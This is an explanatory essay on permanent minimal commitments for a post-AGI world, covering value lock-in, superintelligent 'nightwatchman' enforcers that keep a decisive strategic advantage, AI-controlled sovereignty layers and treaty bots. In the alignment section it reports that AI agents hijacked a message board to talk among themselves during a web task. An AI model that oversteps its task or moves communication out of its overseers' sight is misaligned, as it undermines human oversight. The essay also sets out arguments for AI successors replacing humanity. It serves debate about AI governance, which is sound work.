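# Minimal floors of permanent commitments for a world after artificial general intelligence

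## What is a minimal floor of permanent commitments, and why propose one?

A minimal floor of permanent commitments is a short list of guarantees that a society means to keep forever, whatever else it later decides. Several writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence expect AI to become capable of enforcing rules for as long as civilisation lasts, and they have asked which rules, if any, should be permanent. Typical candidates for these guarantees, or clauses, are safeguards against human extinction, a ban on torture, a right to leave one's community and a limit on how much power anyone can hold. Later generations can settle whatever the clauses leave out.

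Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, at least as well as they can. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain.

Lock-in is a state of affairs in which some value, rule or distribution of power becomes practically impossible to change for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) define it more exactly, saying that a feature of the world locks in at a given moment if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards. They prefer this to a definition based on what anyone is able to change, because someone might design the people or AIs in charge never to want a change, even if they could make it. By their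 definition, human extinction is also a lock-in, and so is a floor, though a deliberate and partial one.

### Utopias, rights and temporary rules

A utopia specifies an end state, including how people will live, what they will value, and who will own what. A floor rules some things out, guarantees others, and leaves the rest open. It is also more modest than what MacAskill calls viatopia, an intermediate society on track for a near-best future. A floor differs from a utopia in degree, because its clauses can range from thin ones, which settle few questions about how to live, to thick ones, which settle many. A long enough list of thick clauses would amount to a utopia.

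Ordinary rights differ from a floor because a later majority can repeal them. *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib's defence of markets and democracy as the right institutions for the far future, treats this as a strength. Losers accept an election because they expect to win a later one, and every policy is provisional. Constitutions make some matters harder to change, as the US Bill of Rights does, but not impossible. Americans added Prohibition to their constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. A clause of a floor cannot be repealed unless its drafters provide a way to do so, and Finnveden and his co-authors think the drafters might want to. They suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

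A temporary safety rule, such as a ten-year halt to some line of weapons research, may not lapse when it is supposed to. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes a government that can secure its position for only ten years, but uses those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. He applies the same reasoning to floors, warning that a world that starts by committing to some minimal moral norms could slide into a much more thorough lock-in.

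### Why AGI might make permanent rules feasible

No value system has ever been permanent, though some have lasted a long time. A Happier World's video on value lock-in gives the example of Confucianism, which Chinese dynasties favoured for about two thousand years. The last dynasty fell in 1912, and the Communist Party later suppressed the doctrine. Regimes generally fail because leaders die and their successors disagree with them, soldiers change sides, or foreigners invade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove each of these causes. They claim that this will be feasible, not that it is likely, and their argument assumes only human-level AI.

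The argument starts with the problem of recording a goal. Writing preserves very little of what its authors thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would say about a technology they never imagined. With AGI, a society could store a whole mind that understands the goal and ask it new questions as they arise. That mind could be an emulated human brain or an AI that has spent a long time discussing hard cases with the founders.

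The stored mind is digital, so it can last without decay. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping between one check and the next, independently of the other copies. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong answer is about 1 in 3,400. With five it is about 1 in 100,000, and each further pair of copies cuts it roughly thirtyfold. Real error-correcting codes are much more efficient than simple copying. Similar redundancy can protect computation against hardware faults with tolerable overhead, since a calculation of *w* steps then needs on the order of *w* log *w* steps.

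All of this assumes that errors occur independently, but a meteor that hits a data centre damages every bit at once. Keeping copies in many places means that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could destroy them all. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century for existential catastrophe from natural causes. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their global harm by blocking sunlight, and an AI civilisation with nuclear power could keep running until the sky cleared.

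Preserving a goal has no effect unless somebody acts on it, and the argument is weaker on this point. The institution has to build AI that really pursues the goal. This is the alignment problem, which nobody has solved. Finnveden and his co-authors think solving an easier version would be enough. The AI would not have to be superhuman, its values would only have to be close to the founders', and it would not have to compete with less careful designs, because the institution could ban them. Present systems are some way from meeting even this easier standard. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that researchers found 18,000 posts from autonomous AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had hijacked a German message board to communicate with one another during a web-retrieval task.

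Even a well-aligned AI's values might drift as it learned about the world. The proposed remedy is for the institution to consult a fresh copy of the stored original in each hard case, telling it only what it needs to know to make a ruling. The institution can also give many copies the evidence in different orders and check whether they agree. MacAskill compares this to replacing the Supreme Court with the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. If some argument reliably changed the copies' minds, a cautious institution could forbid the argument, or in the extreme case halt philosophy altogether. This is the most disturbing part of the scheme, because a confused or incoherent set of values could last as long as a wise one.

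The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that immortality produces stable values. He notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change a great deal, and that software rots even though it is immortal. These are fair examples, but none involves an organisation that can restart its founders in their original condition, and the scheme in *AGI and Lock-in* relies heavily on that ability. *AGI and Lock-in* does admit that it cannot identify and exclude every source of drift.

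The last requirement is enforcement. AI workers would do every job on which the institution's survival depended, so a strike or a mutiny by humans could not bring it down. The institution could also afford one AI observer per person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that, by one estimate, had roughly the computing power of a human brain, and a society with AGI would be far richer and have cheaper computing. Finnveden and his co-authors suspect that much less monitoring would be enough, perhaps only what is needed to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

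They are most confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, since a society that accepted complete stagnation could manage it. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible, leaving aside an encounter with aliens.

### The assumption of a dominant institution

The argument about enforcement applies to a "dominant institution", one with uncontested military and economic superiority, the ability to produce any number of loyal AIs, and a determination to survive. A large majority of the world's economic and military powers might agree to create it. Goldstein and Salib reply that no entity in history has met this description. They think the real question about lock-in is whether one could arise, which depends more on politics than technology. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to stop anyone from becoming so dominant. They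 also see no reason why the many factions of a liberal society would permanently give up power when contracts and legislation already let them make binding deals of limited length. The philosopher Eric Schliesser had made a related complaint in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), that the premise requires the great powers to agree on something close to world peace.

*AGI and Lock-in* anticipates some of this. It argues that world government has been technically possible only for a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future. It also suggests that values might stabilise without a single ruler, once people stop ageing and technology stops changing. MacAskill adds other routes to stability. Two countries could build their armies and police out of AIs loyal to a treaty between them. Defence might also become so much easier than attack, especially between star systems,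 that whoever first held a territory would keep it indefinitely.

Goldstein and Salib's point is a good reason to think a dominant institution is less likely than the technical argument might suggest. It does not show that one is impossible, and an intelligence explosion that left one country far ahead of the rest would be a new situation. But the point weakens the case for a floor more than it weakens the fear of lock-in, because bad values could become permanent in one well-defended territory after another, while a universal ban on torture needs an enforcer that can reach all of them. Without one, a floor would be a treaty that binds only its signatories. Some proposals therefore give the job to a superintelligent "nightwatchman" that enforces a short code and otherwise leaves people alone.

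### The lock-in paradox

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that some institutions and ideas may have to be locked in to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the lock-in paradox, in a passage that Hanson quotes. If nothing were fixed, he reasons, cultures would compete, and the ideologies that produce the most military power and try to eliminate their rivals would end up suppressing the others. He mostly wants to protect what lets people change their minds, including certain forms of free speech, political experiment and a diversity of cultures. Prospect's review of the book calls these "meta-values".

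*AGI and Lock-in* gives a probabilistic argument for the same conclusion. If a society has some fixed chance each year of falling into a permanent state, it will almost certainly fall into one eventually. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance passes 63 per cent within a thousand years and 99.99 per cent within ten thousand. So if a society ever reaches a condition in which bad lock-ins are permanently unlikely, some minimal stabilisation has probably already happened. The argument's weakness is its assumption that the yearly chance stays fixed. The chance might fall towards zero as habits and technology change, without anyone decreeing a rule, though relying on that would be a gamble.

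The opposing view is that nobody alive when AGI arrives should decide anything permanent. Some AI alignment researchers hold a version of it. If the Romans had been able to fix their morals for all time, they would have made slavery permanent, and there is no reason to think the present generation has finished learning. On this view, no small group or single society should impose its opinions on the whole future. Schliesser adds that most of MacAskill's own historical examples of lasting lock-in are the work of conquerors, and that one lesson to draw is not to join "team lock-in". MacAskill partly agrees. In a passage quoted by Schliesser (2023) in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, he writes that if lock-in is coming anyway, it should favour open-minded values, but that removing the risk altogether would be better, partly because nobody would then need to race to lock in their values first.

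Researchers who want to decide nothing early usually still want someone to first end the period in which a careless AI project could kill everyone. Only then would the larger questions go to a process that allows moral growth, such as the long reflection, a proposed age of safety and debate before any irreversible step. Ending that period means stopping other people from building certain things for as long as those things stay dangerous, which may be forever, so it looks a lot like a floor with one commitment. And if future people are free to decide everything, they could choose torture. The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, and concerns how many commitments there should be and whether any of them should be impossible to revoke.

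Two other objections are harder to answer. In his review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein notes that openness is itself a contested value and that later generations may regret it, although he thinks it the most prudent choice. Schliesser raises the same objection on behalf of people living now, many of whom hold closed-minded or morally cautious views and have authorised nobody to legislate for humanity. Hanson objects that an authority strong enough to protect deliberation and restrain competition between nations is also strong enough to impose its own values, and he thinks MacAskill never reckons with that danger.

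### Robustness and foreclosure

These disputes suggest two measures for any proposed clause. Robustness is the degree to which people who hold different moral theories can accept the clause. Foreclosure is the value of the good futures the clause rules out or makes harder to reach, so lower is better.

A principle can foreclose very little and still not be robust. *AGI and Lock-in* lists reverence for a particular religion among the goals that an AI institution could preserve. Suppose a mild version required every settled world to hold one short ceremony a year in honour of a named god. It would foreclose almost no good futures, since nearly all of them could include the ceremony. Its robustness would be very poor, because atheists and the followers of every other god would object to the principle however little time the ceremony took.

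## What floors have been proposed, and how do they differ?

The idea of fixing a few rules and letting people live as they like within them predates worries about AI. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that no single society could be best for everybody, because people differ too much in temperament and what they want. He asked readers to imagine that they could create any world, with any inhabitants, but that every rational inhabitant could do the same and leave for the world they created. People would soon leave a world whose creator ruled as an absolute monarch and exploited everyone. The worlds that lasted would be those whose members could not think of another lasting world where they would rather live.

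Nobody can create worlds at will, so Nozick's practical version is a large number of voluntary communities under a minimal state. The state protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does nothing else. Inside a community the rules can be as strict as its members like. A commune can abolish private property and a monastery can forbid marriage, as long as people joined freely and can leave. Nozick thought a free system would even let a person sell himself into slavery. He wanted to show which state was justifiable, and did not propose to make one impossible to repeal.

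Scott Alexander revived the scheme in a 2014 essay, "Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism". Each group gets an island to run as it likes, while a central government prevents wars between islands, deals with harms that spread between them, such as pollution, and guarantees that anyone can leave. Neither writer explains what would permanently limit the central government to these duties, a question that proposals assuming superintelligence try to answer.

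### An enforcer in every star system

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) applies Nozick's minimal state, often called the nightwatchman state, to space. On Earth, governments mostly punish wrongs after the event. But if an aggressor conquered a settled galaxy, nearby galaxies might take millions of years to learn of it and prepare a response, and each would have reasons to leave that work to the others. Strong defences would help each star system govern itself in peace, but Forethought thinks a single rogue system could still do enormous damage.

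A single settled star system could waste resources in a race to claim territory, burning up stars to send more probes at closer to the speed of light. It could destroy everything within reach, if physics allows something like false vacuum decay, in which a bubble expands at the speed of light and destroys all the particles inside it. Or it could create suffering on a scale far beyond factory farming, while its strong defences kept rescuers out. Forethought assumes billions of galaxies with millions of settled systems each, for a total of at least a quadrillion systems. If each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of going badly wrong, about a thousand would, and only one would need to trigger vacuum decay to destroy everything within its reach.

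Forethought concludes that the enforcer must already be in place before it is needed. It proposes putting a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, in every inhabited system to enforce a universal code of three rules: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. The idea comes from a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In the passage Forethought quotes, the AI only stops colonies from sending out probes to seize what belongs to others, which is a much narrower job than the one Forethought gives it.

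Every probe that leaves the solar system must carry an AI called a nightwatchman. As the probe's colony grows, the nightwatchman maintains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all opposition. To keep that advantage, it may have to monitor industrial growth and vet each new superintelligence, which must either share its aims or be unable to interfere with it. The nightwatchman or a trusted delegate also audits how the inhabitants use computing power and other resources. It stops any probe that tries to leave the colony's system without a copy of it on board, or that breaks any agreed rules against wasteful racing. The inhabitants otherwise govern themselves.

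The nightwatchman could also do two optional jobs. The first is to enforce contracts between people too far apart to check on each other. In Forethought's example, Earl, on Earth, devotes resources to hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible), and in return Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl's mind. From a distance, a computer producing pleasure probably looks much like a computer running Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl finds out two million years later, having kept his side of the deal all that time. A nightwatchman at each end could verify the deal if both parties asked. The second job the AI might do is collect taxes for public goods such as defence against aliens. This would depart greatly from Nozick, who put taxes on earnings on a par with forced labour.

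Legitimate authorities could amend the code, for example through a vote of everyone, and if somebody discovered a new way to destroy the universe, every nightwatchman would receive a warning to look out for it. Because these updates cannot travel faster than light, a nightwatchman in Andromeda would get a warning from Earth more than two million years late. This delay is a good reason to accept Forethought's suggestion that expansion might wait until humanity is close to technological maturity and knows better what the nightwatchmen have to prevent.

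The hardest requirement is reliability, which Forethought sets at 100 per cent. There would be so many nightwatchmen that some would almost certainly go rogue or break, just as some of the systems they guard would almost certainly go rogue. Even a failure rate of one in a trillion would leave about a thousand systems unguarded. Error correction and formally verified software might greatly reduce the rate. But identical nightwatchmen would share any bug, and each could overwhelm the system it guards. Nightwatchmen of different designs would not all fail together, but using more designs makes it more likely that one is flawed. Forethought sees no clean solution to this trade-off. It also concedes that surveillance would be fairly extensive, and says it would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the narrow code.

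In one variant, the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers have reached every star system they can and galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. Vacuum decay in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the rest. But, as Forethought acknowledges, the victims of a cruel society within a galaxy would lose their protection. The ban on astronomical suffering is therefore temporary in this version, though it would last a very long time.

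### Longer lists of rights

Forethought got the idea from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that sets out a plan for the whole transition to superintelligence. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race and delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this plan but does not expect it to happen. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the constitutional part in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. When people are very certain that their AIs are aligned, they hand them what he calls the sovereignty layer of government, while humans keep running the policy layer. A president still makes day-to-day decisions, but if the president attempts a coup or orders a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses.

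The plan's epilogue and its supplement on space governance add a set of universal rights, described here from other writers' quotations and summaries. The rights rule out torture and slavery, though the supplement admits that an advanced superintelligence might need to think hard to find the exact boundaries of each. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* strongly supports these rights but criticizes the epilogue's tradable claims on galaxies. In the discussion below that essay, its writer suggests that forcibly aligning one's offspring with oneself could reasonably count as a violation. If so, the rights would extend well beyond physical cruelty to how people raise children or design new minds.

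One reader objected that an AI able to settle what counts as torture could probably settle most of moral philosophy with a little more time, so the delegates might as well ask it for the best possible arrangement and negotiate afterwards. Someone replying from the scenario's side largely accepted this, explaining that the aim was to sketch a possible solution in concrete detail, since "ask the AIs" makes a thin story. The universal rights are therefore better read as an example of a floor than as a draft treaty. The sovereignty layer is a firmer proposal. Even before any rights are drafted, it serves much of the purpose of a floor because it puts some decisions permanently beyond any human government's control.

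Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) offers many more candidates in a long series of short claims, which they present "very tentatively" and do not officially endorse. A good number would serve as clauses in a charter, though Bostrom and Shulman were not writing one. Many concern digital minds, which run on computer hardware and include both AIs and emulated human brains. These minds may have interests of their own. One claim is that two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. Another is that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it.

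Unlike Nozick, Bostrom and Shulman do not think consent is enough. A developer could engineer a mind to consent, or an unusually compliant mind could copy itself to meet employers' demand for such workers until the copies formed an enormous exploited underclass. So they would also discourage anyone from making a mind whose life will probably be wretched, even one that would endorse having been made. Other propositions would guarantee every person at least a fantastically good life and, more ambitiously, a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. Several groups in society would jointly control any AI army or police force, to prevent coups. People would have some protection from AIs with extreme powers of persuasion.

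Bostrom and Shulman also argue for making some of this last. Wars, revolutions and expropriations have happened at fairly regular intervals, and a society of digital minds could live through its history much faster than humans do. Suppose a major upheaval comes every fifty years and digital society runs a thousand times faster. A person would then face an upheaval about every eighteen days, or some 1,600 in an eighty-year life. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections". The thousandfold speed-up is only an illustration, and upheavals may not speed up as much as thought does. Even a tenfold speed-up in upheavals would mean one every five years, and few people's savings or liberties would survive many of those.

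For enforcement, Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AIs that parties build to carry out a permanent agreement. Two powers that distrust each other could build one together, but this fails if one of them is too unskilled to notice a flaw the other has hidden in it. The less skilled party could instead design the bot and the more skilled party inspect it, if the less skilled party is able to design one. An AI inspector with full access to private computers could report whether it had found a crime and then discard its memory of everything else. These methods could enforce bad clauses as well as good ones. They note that exact copies of a committed mind could enforce minority rights or tyrannical rule equally well.

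Perhaps for that reason, the *Propositions* also warn against "making too many specific permanent choices early", especially any that might remove the will to reverse them. Their proposals about peace are consistent with this warning only if the list of permanent commitments is short. Turning the *Propositions* into a floor would require cutting most of them.

Lists can be longer and more demanding still. *Human dignity a review* comments on a draft set of human rights for a world transformed by AI, which includes enough material security to flourish, universal medical care, and access to knowledge and education. The draft also protects possessions that are an extension of the self. The reviewer grants that this covers someone's clothes, but asks whether it covers all of a trillionaire's assets, and whether it would then forbid taxing them. Rights of this kind make sense in a charter that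 legislatures and courts can revise, but an AI that enforced them forever would have to take a side on the welfare state.

### Conditions and institutions in place of permanent rules

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes that society aim for a good position from which to choose its future, which he calls viatopia. He does not specify which rules should secure that position. He offers viatopia as an alternative to utopian and "protopian" thinking. Utopians have been confident and wrong in every generation. Protopians, a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problem and then the next one. MacAskill sees much to like in this approach, but thinks it gives no help when many huge problems arrive at once and compete for attention. He thinks a society can be like a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that an education keeps options open.

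MacAskill derives the content of viatopia from an analogy with John Rawls's primary goods, the things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. Societal primary goods are things that would help a society whatever future its people are aiming for. He suggests plentiful material goods, advanced technology and scientific knowledge, enough cooperation to prevent wars and let everyone benefit from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also includes conditions that help a society choose its direction. A wide range of futures should stay possible, people should be able to reflect on their values and want to do so, better arguments should win out over time, and decision-making should let people realise what they value as fully as possible.

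MacAskill calls the list provisional. Most of its items could not be written as binding commitments, since nobody can violate "scientific knowledge" and no enforcer could say when a society had enough of it. His advice in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also leans away from permanent rules. It recommends delaying decisions about space and making new arrangements for global governance explicitly temporary. The exception is the last condition on the list, that viatopian structures should be too stable for anyone to overturn easily. To meet it, a society would have to decide which structures to protect and from whom, and those decisions would resemble a floor.

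Goldstein and Salib think the existing tools of liberalism are enough. They would keep markets and democracy, on Earth and across space, and adapt them as new problems arise. They call viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal" because both sound liberal in the abstract but risk illiberalism in practice. They compare today's pessimists about AI to Marx, who identified real trends in early industrial society, including downward pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, and predicted a crisis that would require a different system. Instead, wages rose and democracies built welfare states. Nobody could have predicted the details, such as that coal miners' successors would be ultrasound technicians.

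Goldstein and Salib argue that most of the standard arguments for markets and democracy survive advanced AI, space settlement and explosive growth. Much of the information a central planner needs is tacit, and some of it does not exist until a buyer faces a price and makes a choice, so an AI planner might still lack it even if it processed information far better than any ministry. Elections give leaders a reason to provide public goods, because a leader who needs millions of supporters cannot afford to bribe them one at a time. Democracy also lets the rich make a credible promise to share. Without it, the poor expect any concession to vanish once the threat of revolt has passed. The argument that weakens is that majority votes pool scattered knowledge, which will matter less when technology makes each individual's predictions very accurate.

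Their picture of a good far future partly resembles Nozick's. Large parts of the reachable universe agree to basic constitutional ground rules, enough for peaceful relations, with a hierarchy of federations above them. The wider a level extends, the fewer obligations its members have. This is a minimal floor set by agreement, in a system designed to let people change their minds.

Goldstein and Salib disagree most sharply with Forethought over harms that spread. They argue that such harms are almost always local, like the danger a driver poses to other traffic, and that the effects most likely to reach everybody are benefits such as scientific discoveries. This is right as a description of history, but vacuum decay, if it is possible, would be the exception, and taxes and lawsuits would be useless against it because nobody would survive to collect or sue. Extreme suffering raises a different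 problem. Torturing prisoners in a closed colony may affect no outsider, and the prisoners have no vote and nothing to trade. Markets and elections work through people who can take part in them, so Goldstein and Salib's arguments support keeping property rules revisable much better than they support doing without a fixed ban on torture.

Their system may also need at least one rule that is hard to repeal. They accept that liberal institutions will need updating, perhaps radically, and give the example of AI voters who can easily reproduce. Bostrom and Shulman say that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. If it leaves the matter to a simple majority, whoever makes the most voters can decide it. A democracy would have to choose before the copying started, and then protect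 that choice from the majorities that copying could create.

### The proposals side by side

All six proposals cover property or resources in some way, from Nozick's defence of what people already own to Bostrom and Shulman's guaranteed shares. Only Nozick makes a right to leave central, and only Bostrom and Shulman ask for protection from superhuman persuasion. In the table, "aim" marks a condition that a proposal favours but does not make a rule, and "by vote" marks a matter that it leaves to ordinary democratic decision. A dash means that the proposal has no such clause, but under *AI 2040* it means only that other writers do not report one.

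| Clause | Nightwatchman (Forethought) | *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project) | Bostrom and Shulman | Nozick | Viatopia (Forethought) | Goldstein and Salib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from catastrophe | Yes | Yes, through AI control of weapons | Yes | – | Aim | By vote |
| No torture or extreme suffering | Yes, if astronomical | Yes | Yes | Only as a ban on force | – | By vote |
| No slavery, or no work without consent | – | Yes | Yes, including digital minds | – | – | By vote |
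| Property or a share of resources | Existing property | Tradable claims | Minimum shares | Existing property | Aim: abundance | Property, with taxes and transfers by vote |
| Right to leave | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Limits on concentrated power | – | Yes, against coups | Yes, joint control of AI forces | Yes, a minimal state | – | Yes, elections and separated powers |
| Room for deliberation | – | – | Yes | – | Aim | Yes, through democratic debate |
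| Protection from superhuman persuasion | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Enforcer | A superintelligence in each star system | Aligned AIs, with humans making policy | Treaty bots and AI inspectors | The minimal state | None named | Elected governments and courts |

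## What would a guarantee against human extinction or replacement protect?

Almost any floor would include a promise that humanity will survive, and whoever enforces it has to know what counts as humanity. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns shows that philosophers who write about extinction use the word in several incompatible ways. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth. Toby Ord wants the word to cover any new kinds of moral agent that people create. By either definition, the last human being could die without humanity going extinct. Sauchelli similarly points out that writers on AI rarely specify who "we" are. If "we" could include some AIs, we might not be extinct in a world where only those AIs survive.

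A clause against human extinction or replacement could protect at least four different things. A species clause would require that some members of *Homo sapiens* always exist. A living-people clause would forbid killing the people now alive or replacing them by force. A lineage clause would require that some descendants, biological or not, always carry on human values. A control clause would guarantee humans a share in deciding what happens. The table applies each clause to four possible futures.

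| Future | Species clause | Living-people clause | Lineage clause | Control clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses to become digital | Broken | Kept | Kept, if their values carry over | Kept, if the digital people count as human |
| Births decline voluntarily to zero | Broken | Kept | Broken, unless there are digital descendants | Broken once nobody is left |
| Humans survive in comfort without power | Kept | Kept | Kept, at least at first | Broken |
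| Flourishing digital minds replace humanity | Broken | Kept, if nobody uses force | Depends on how the minds came by their values | Broken, unless the minds count as human |

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a version of the first future in which no human organisms remain, but billions of emulated minds, descended from scans of human brains, live in virtual bodies much like ours. He expects many people to feel that this is very different from extinction. A species clause would still forbid it, but a living-people clause would allow it, even if the volunteers were wrong to think they would survive the procedure.

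The decline in births could be slow and painless, with nobody dying early. If women have one child each on average, every generation is about half the size of the one before. A population of eight billion would fall below 8,000 after twenty generations, or roughly six hundred years.

A species clause also permits some terrible futures. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman, a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason, and a world in which every human life is wretched. *Homo sapiens* survives in all three. A lineage clause handles the virus case better, but it requires someone to decide which changes in values are acceptable. Mogensen suggests that people who want to conserve what already exists will ask how closely future minds resemble present ones, while others will ask whether the values changed for good reasons and, if they did, will accept very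 alien descendants.

### What would be bad about extinction

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because its survivors could rebuild and their descendants could live good lives for a very long time. This conclusion follows naturally from the total view, which measures the value of a future by adding up the welfare of everyone in it.

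That sum might be negative. Parfit later wrote that our descendants might make the future very good, but Mogensen remarks that "might" is much weaker than "will". The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor thought that the rest of the living world would probably greet our extinction with "a hearty 'Good riddance!'" *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) defines antinatalism as the view that extinction is better than survival even if future people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off.

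Even with an optimistic forecast, the total view supports a species clause only conditionally. On this view, a happy digital mind is as valuable as an equally happy human, so the better population is whichever produces more welfare from the available resources.

Person-affecting views judge an act by what it does to particular people. Finneron-Burns's earlier paper, *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017), takes a contractualist approach, on which an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She concludes that only the last two count. This supports a clause protecting living people and suggests that a gentle, voluntary decline in births would wrong nobody.

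Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that possible people can have claims too. They use Parfit's idea that existing can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing, since a person who never exists has no level of welfare to compare. They add that these claims may be weaker than those of existing people. This answers the worry that everyone would be obliged to have as many children as possible, but it leaves open how weak the claims are, and a weak claim may not justify a permanent rule about births.

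Johann Frick, in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), argues that humanity has final value (value for its own sake) and that the right response is to sustain it. This explains why it might matter that humanity lasts, even if the same number of people could instead live all at once. Frick compares valuing humanity to cherishing something without wanting more of it. Finneron-Burns answers that people can protect the Great Sphinx without building another, but that humanity is more like a forest, which dies unless somebody plants new trees. Sustaining humanity, as Frick proposes, therefore requires at least some people to have children, and a clause based on his view would have to specify what happens if nobody wants to.

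Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against all views that give humanity a value beyond the welfare of its members. He starts with a future in which every life is just barely not worth living, and changes one life at a time until every life is just barely worth living. Presumably the first future is worse than extinction and the last is better. If humanity has extra value, there should be some point in the sequence where survival is better than extinction even though bad lives still outweigh good ones. Fanciullo finds this implausible, and thinks that Frick and others can avoid it only by placing arbitrary limits on when the extra value counts. But the implication is not very strange when the good and bad lives almost balance. On Fanciullo's preferred view, extinction would be better even if total welfare fell short of zero by the equivalent of one headache, and many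 people would find that harder to accept.

Samuel Scheffler argues that people alive now have a stake in those who come after them. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines that everybody becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He expects that many people would lose confidence in the value of what they are doing, because medical research, scholarship and political reform contribute to projects that outlast any one person. In a later book, which Fanciullo discusses, Scheffler adds that some reasons to extend the chain of human generations do not depend on anybody's attachments. He writes about human successors, but a composer might be satisfied with digital heirs who understood her music. The part of his argument about shared projects therefore supports a lineage clause at least as well as a species clause.

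### The case for artificial successors

Some writers think that humanity should welcome its replacement. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (Erler, 2024) traces the idea to Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994. The most careful defence is *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017). It assumes that people will be able to build minds with any morally relevant trait, including consciousness, love and artistic insight, and that designers will find it fairly easy to leave out human vices.

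Shiller begins with a principle that most people accept: it is wrong to make life much worse for future generations for a small benefit now. This holds even though the choice changes who will be born. The victims of global warming, for example, may owe their existence to the policies that caused it. Since no particular future person is worse off, the wrong must lie in choosing a future with lower welfare. Shiller sees no good reason why the same reasoning should not favour choosing a much better future when people now would lose little.

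Humans age, fall ill, want things they cannot have and treat one another cruelly, because evolution selected for survival, not happiness. Artificial minds could be wise, kind and permanently healthy. The land, energy and materials that support a human life could instead support a better artificial one, so Shiller concludes that "the good and decent thing" is for our species to replace itself. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each human generation would be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He allows that reproductive autonomy may give people the final say over what kind of children to have. He answers the objection that struggle and imperfection give life its depth by saying that designers can make artificial minds imperfect too.

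Other defenders of replacement worry less about the comfort of the last humans. In May 2026, Vox reported in *The people who want AI to replace humanity* that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had attended a gathering on the subject. In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing that digital minds should take over. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, describes the movement as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Shiller, by contrast, thinks replacement is good because the new minds would have better lives, so he would have no reason to make way for an intelligent system that felt nothing.

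The weakest point in Shiller's case is therefore his assumption that artificial minds can be conscious, which he makes after a short argument that artificial parts could do whatever neurons do. If he is wrong, replacing humans would end all the welfare it was meant to increase, and no humans would be left to notice the mistake. This uncertainty is a strong reason not to replace humans, but only until somebody resolves it.

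Shiller's argument also depends on competition for "our planet's resources". Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A civilisation that could use the rest could leave the whole planet to biological humans and lose almost nothing. Shiller could say that even this small share would do more good elsewhere. But the benefit of ending humanity would then be relatively tiny, and the case for it would rest on a strict version of the total view.

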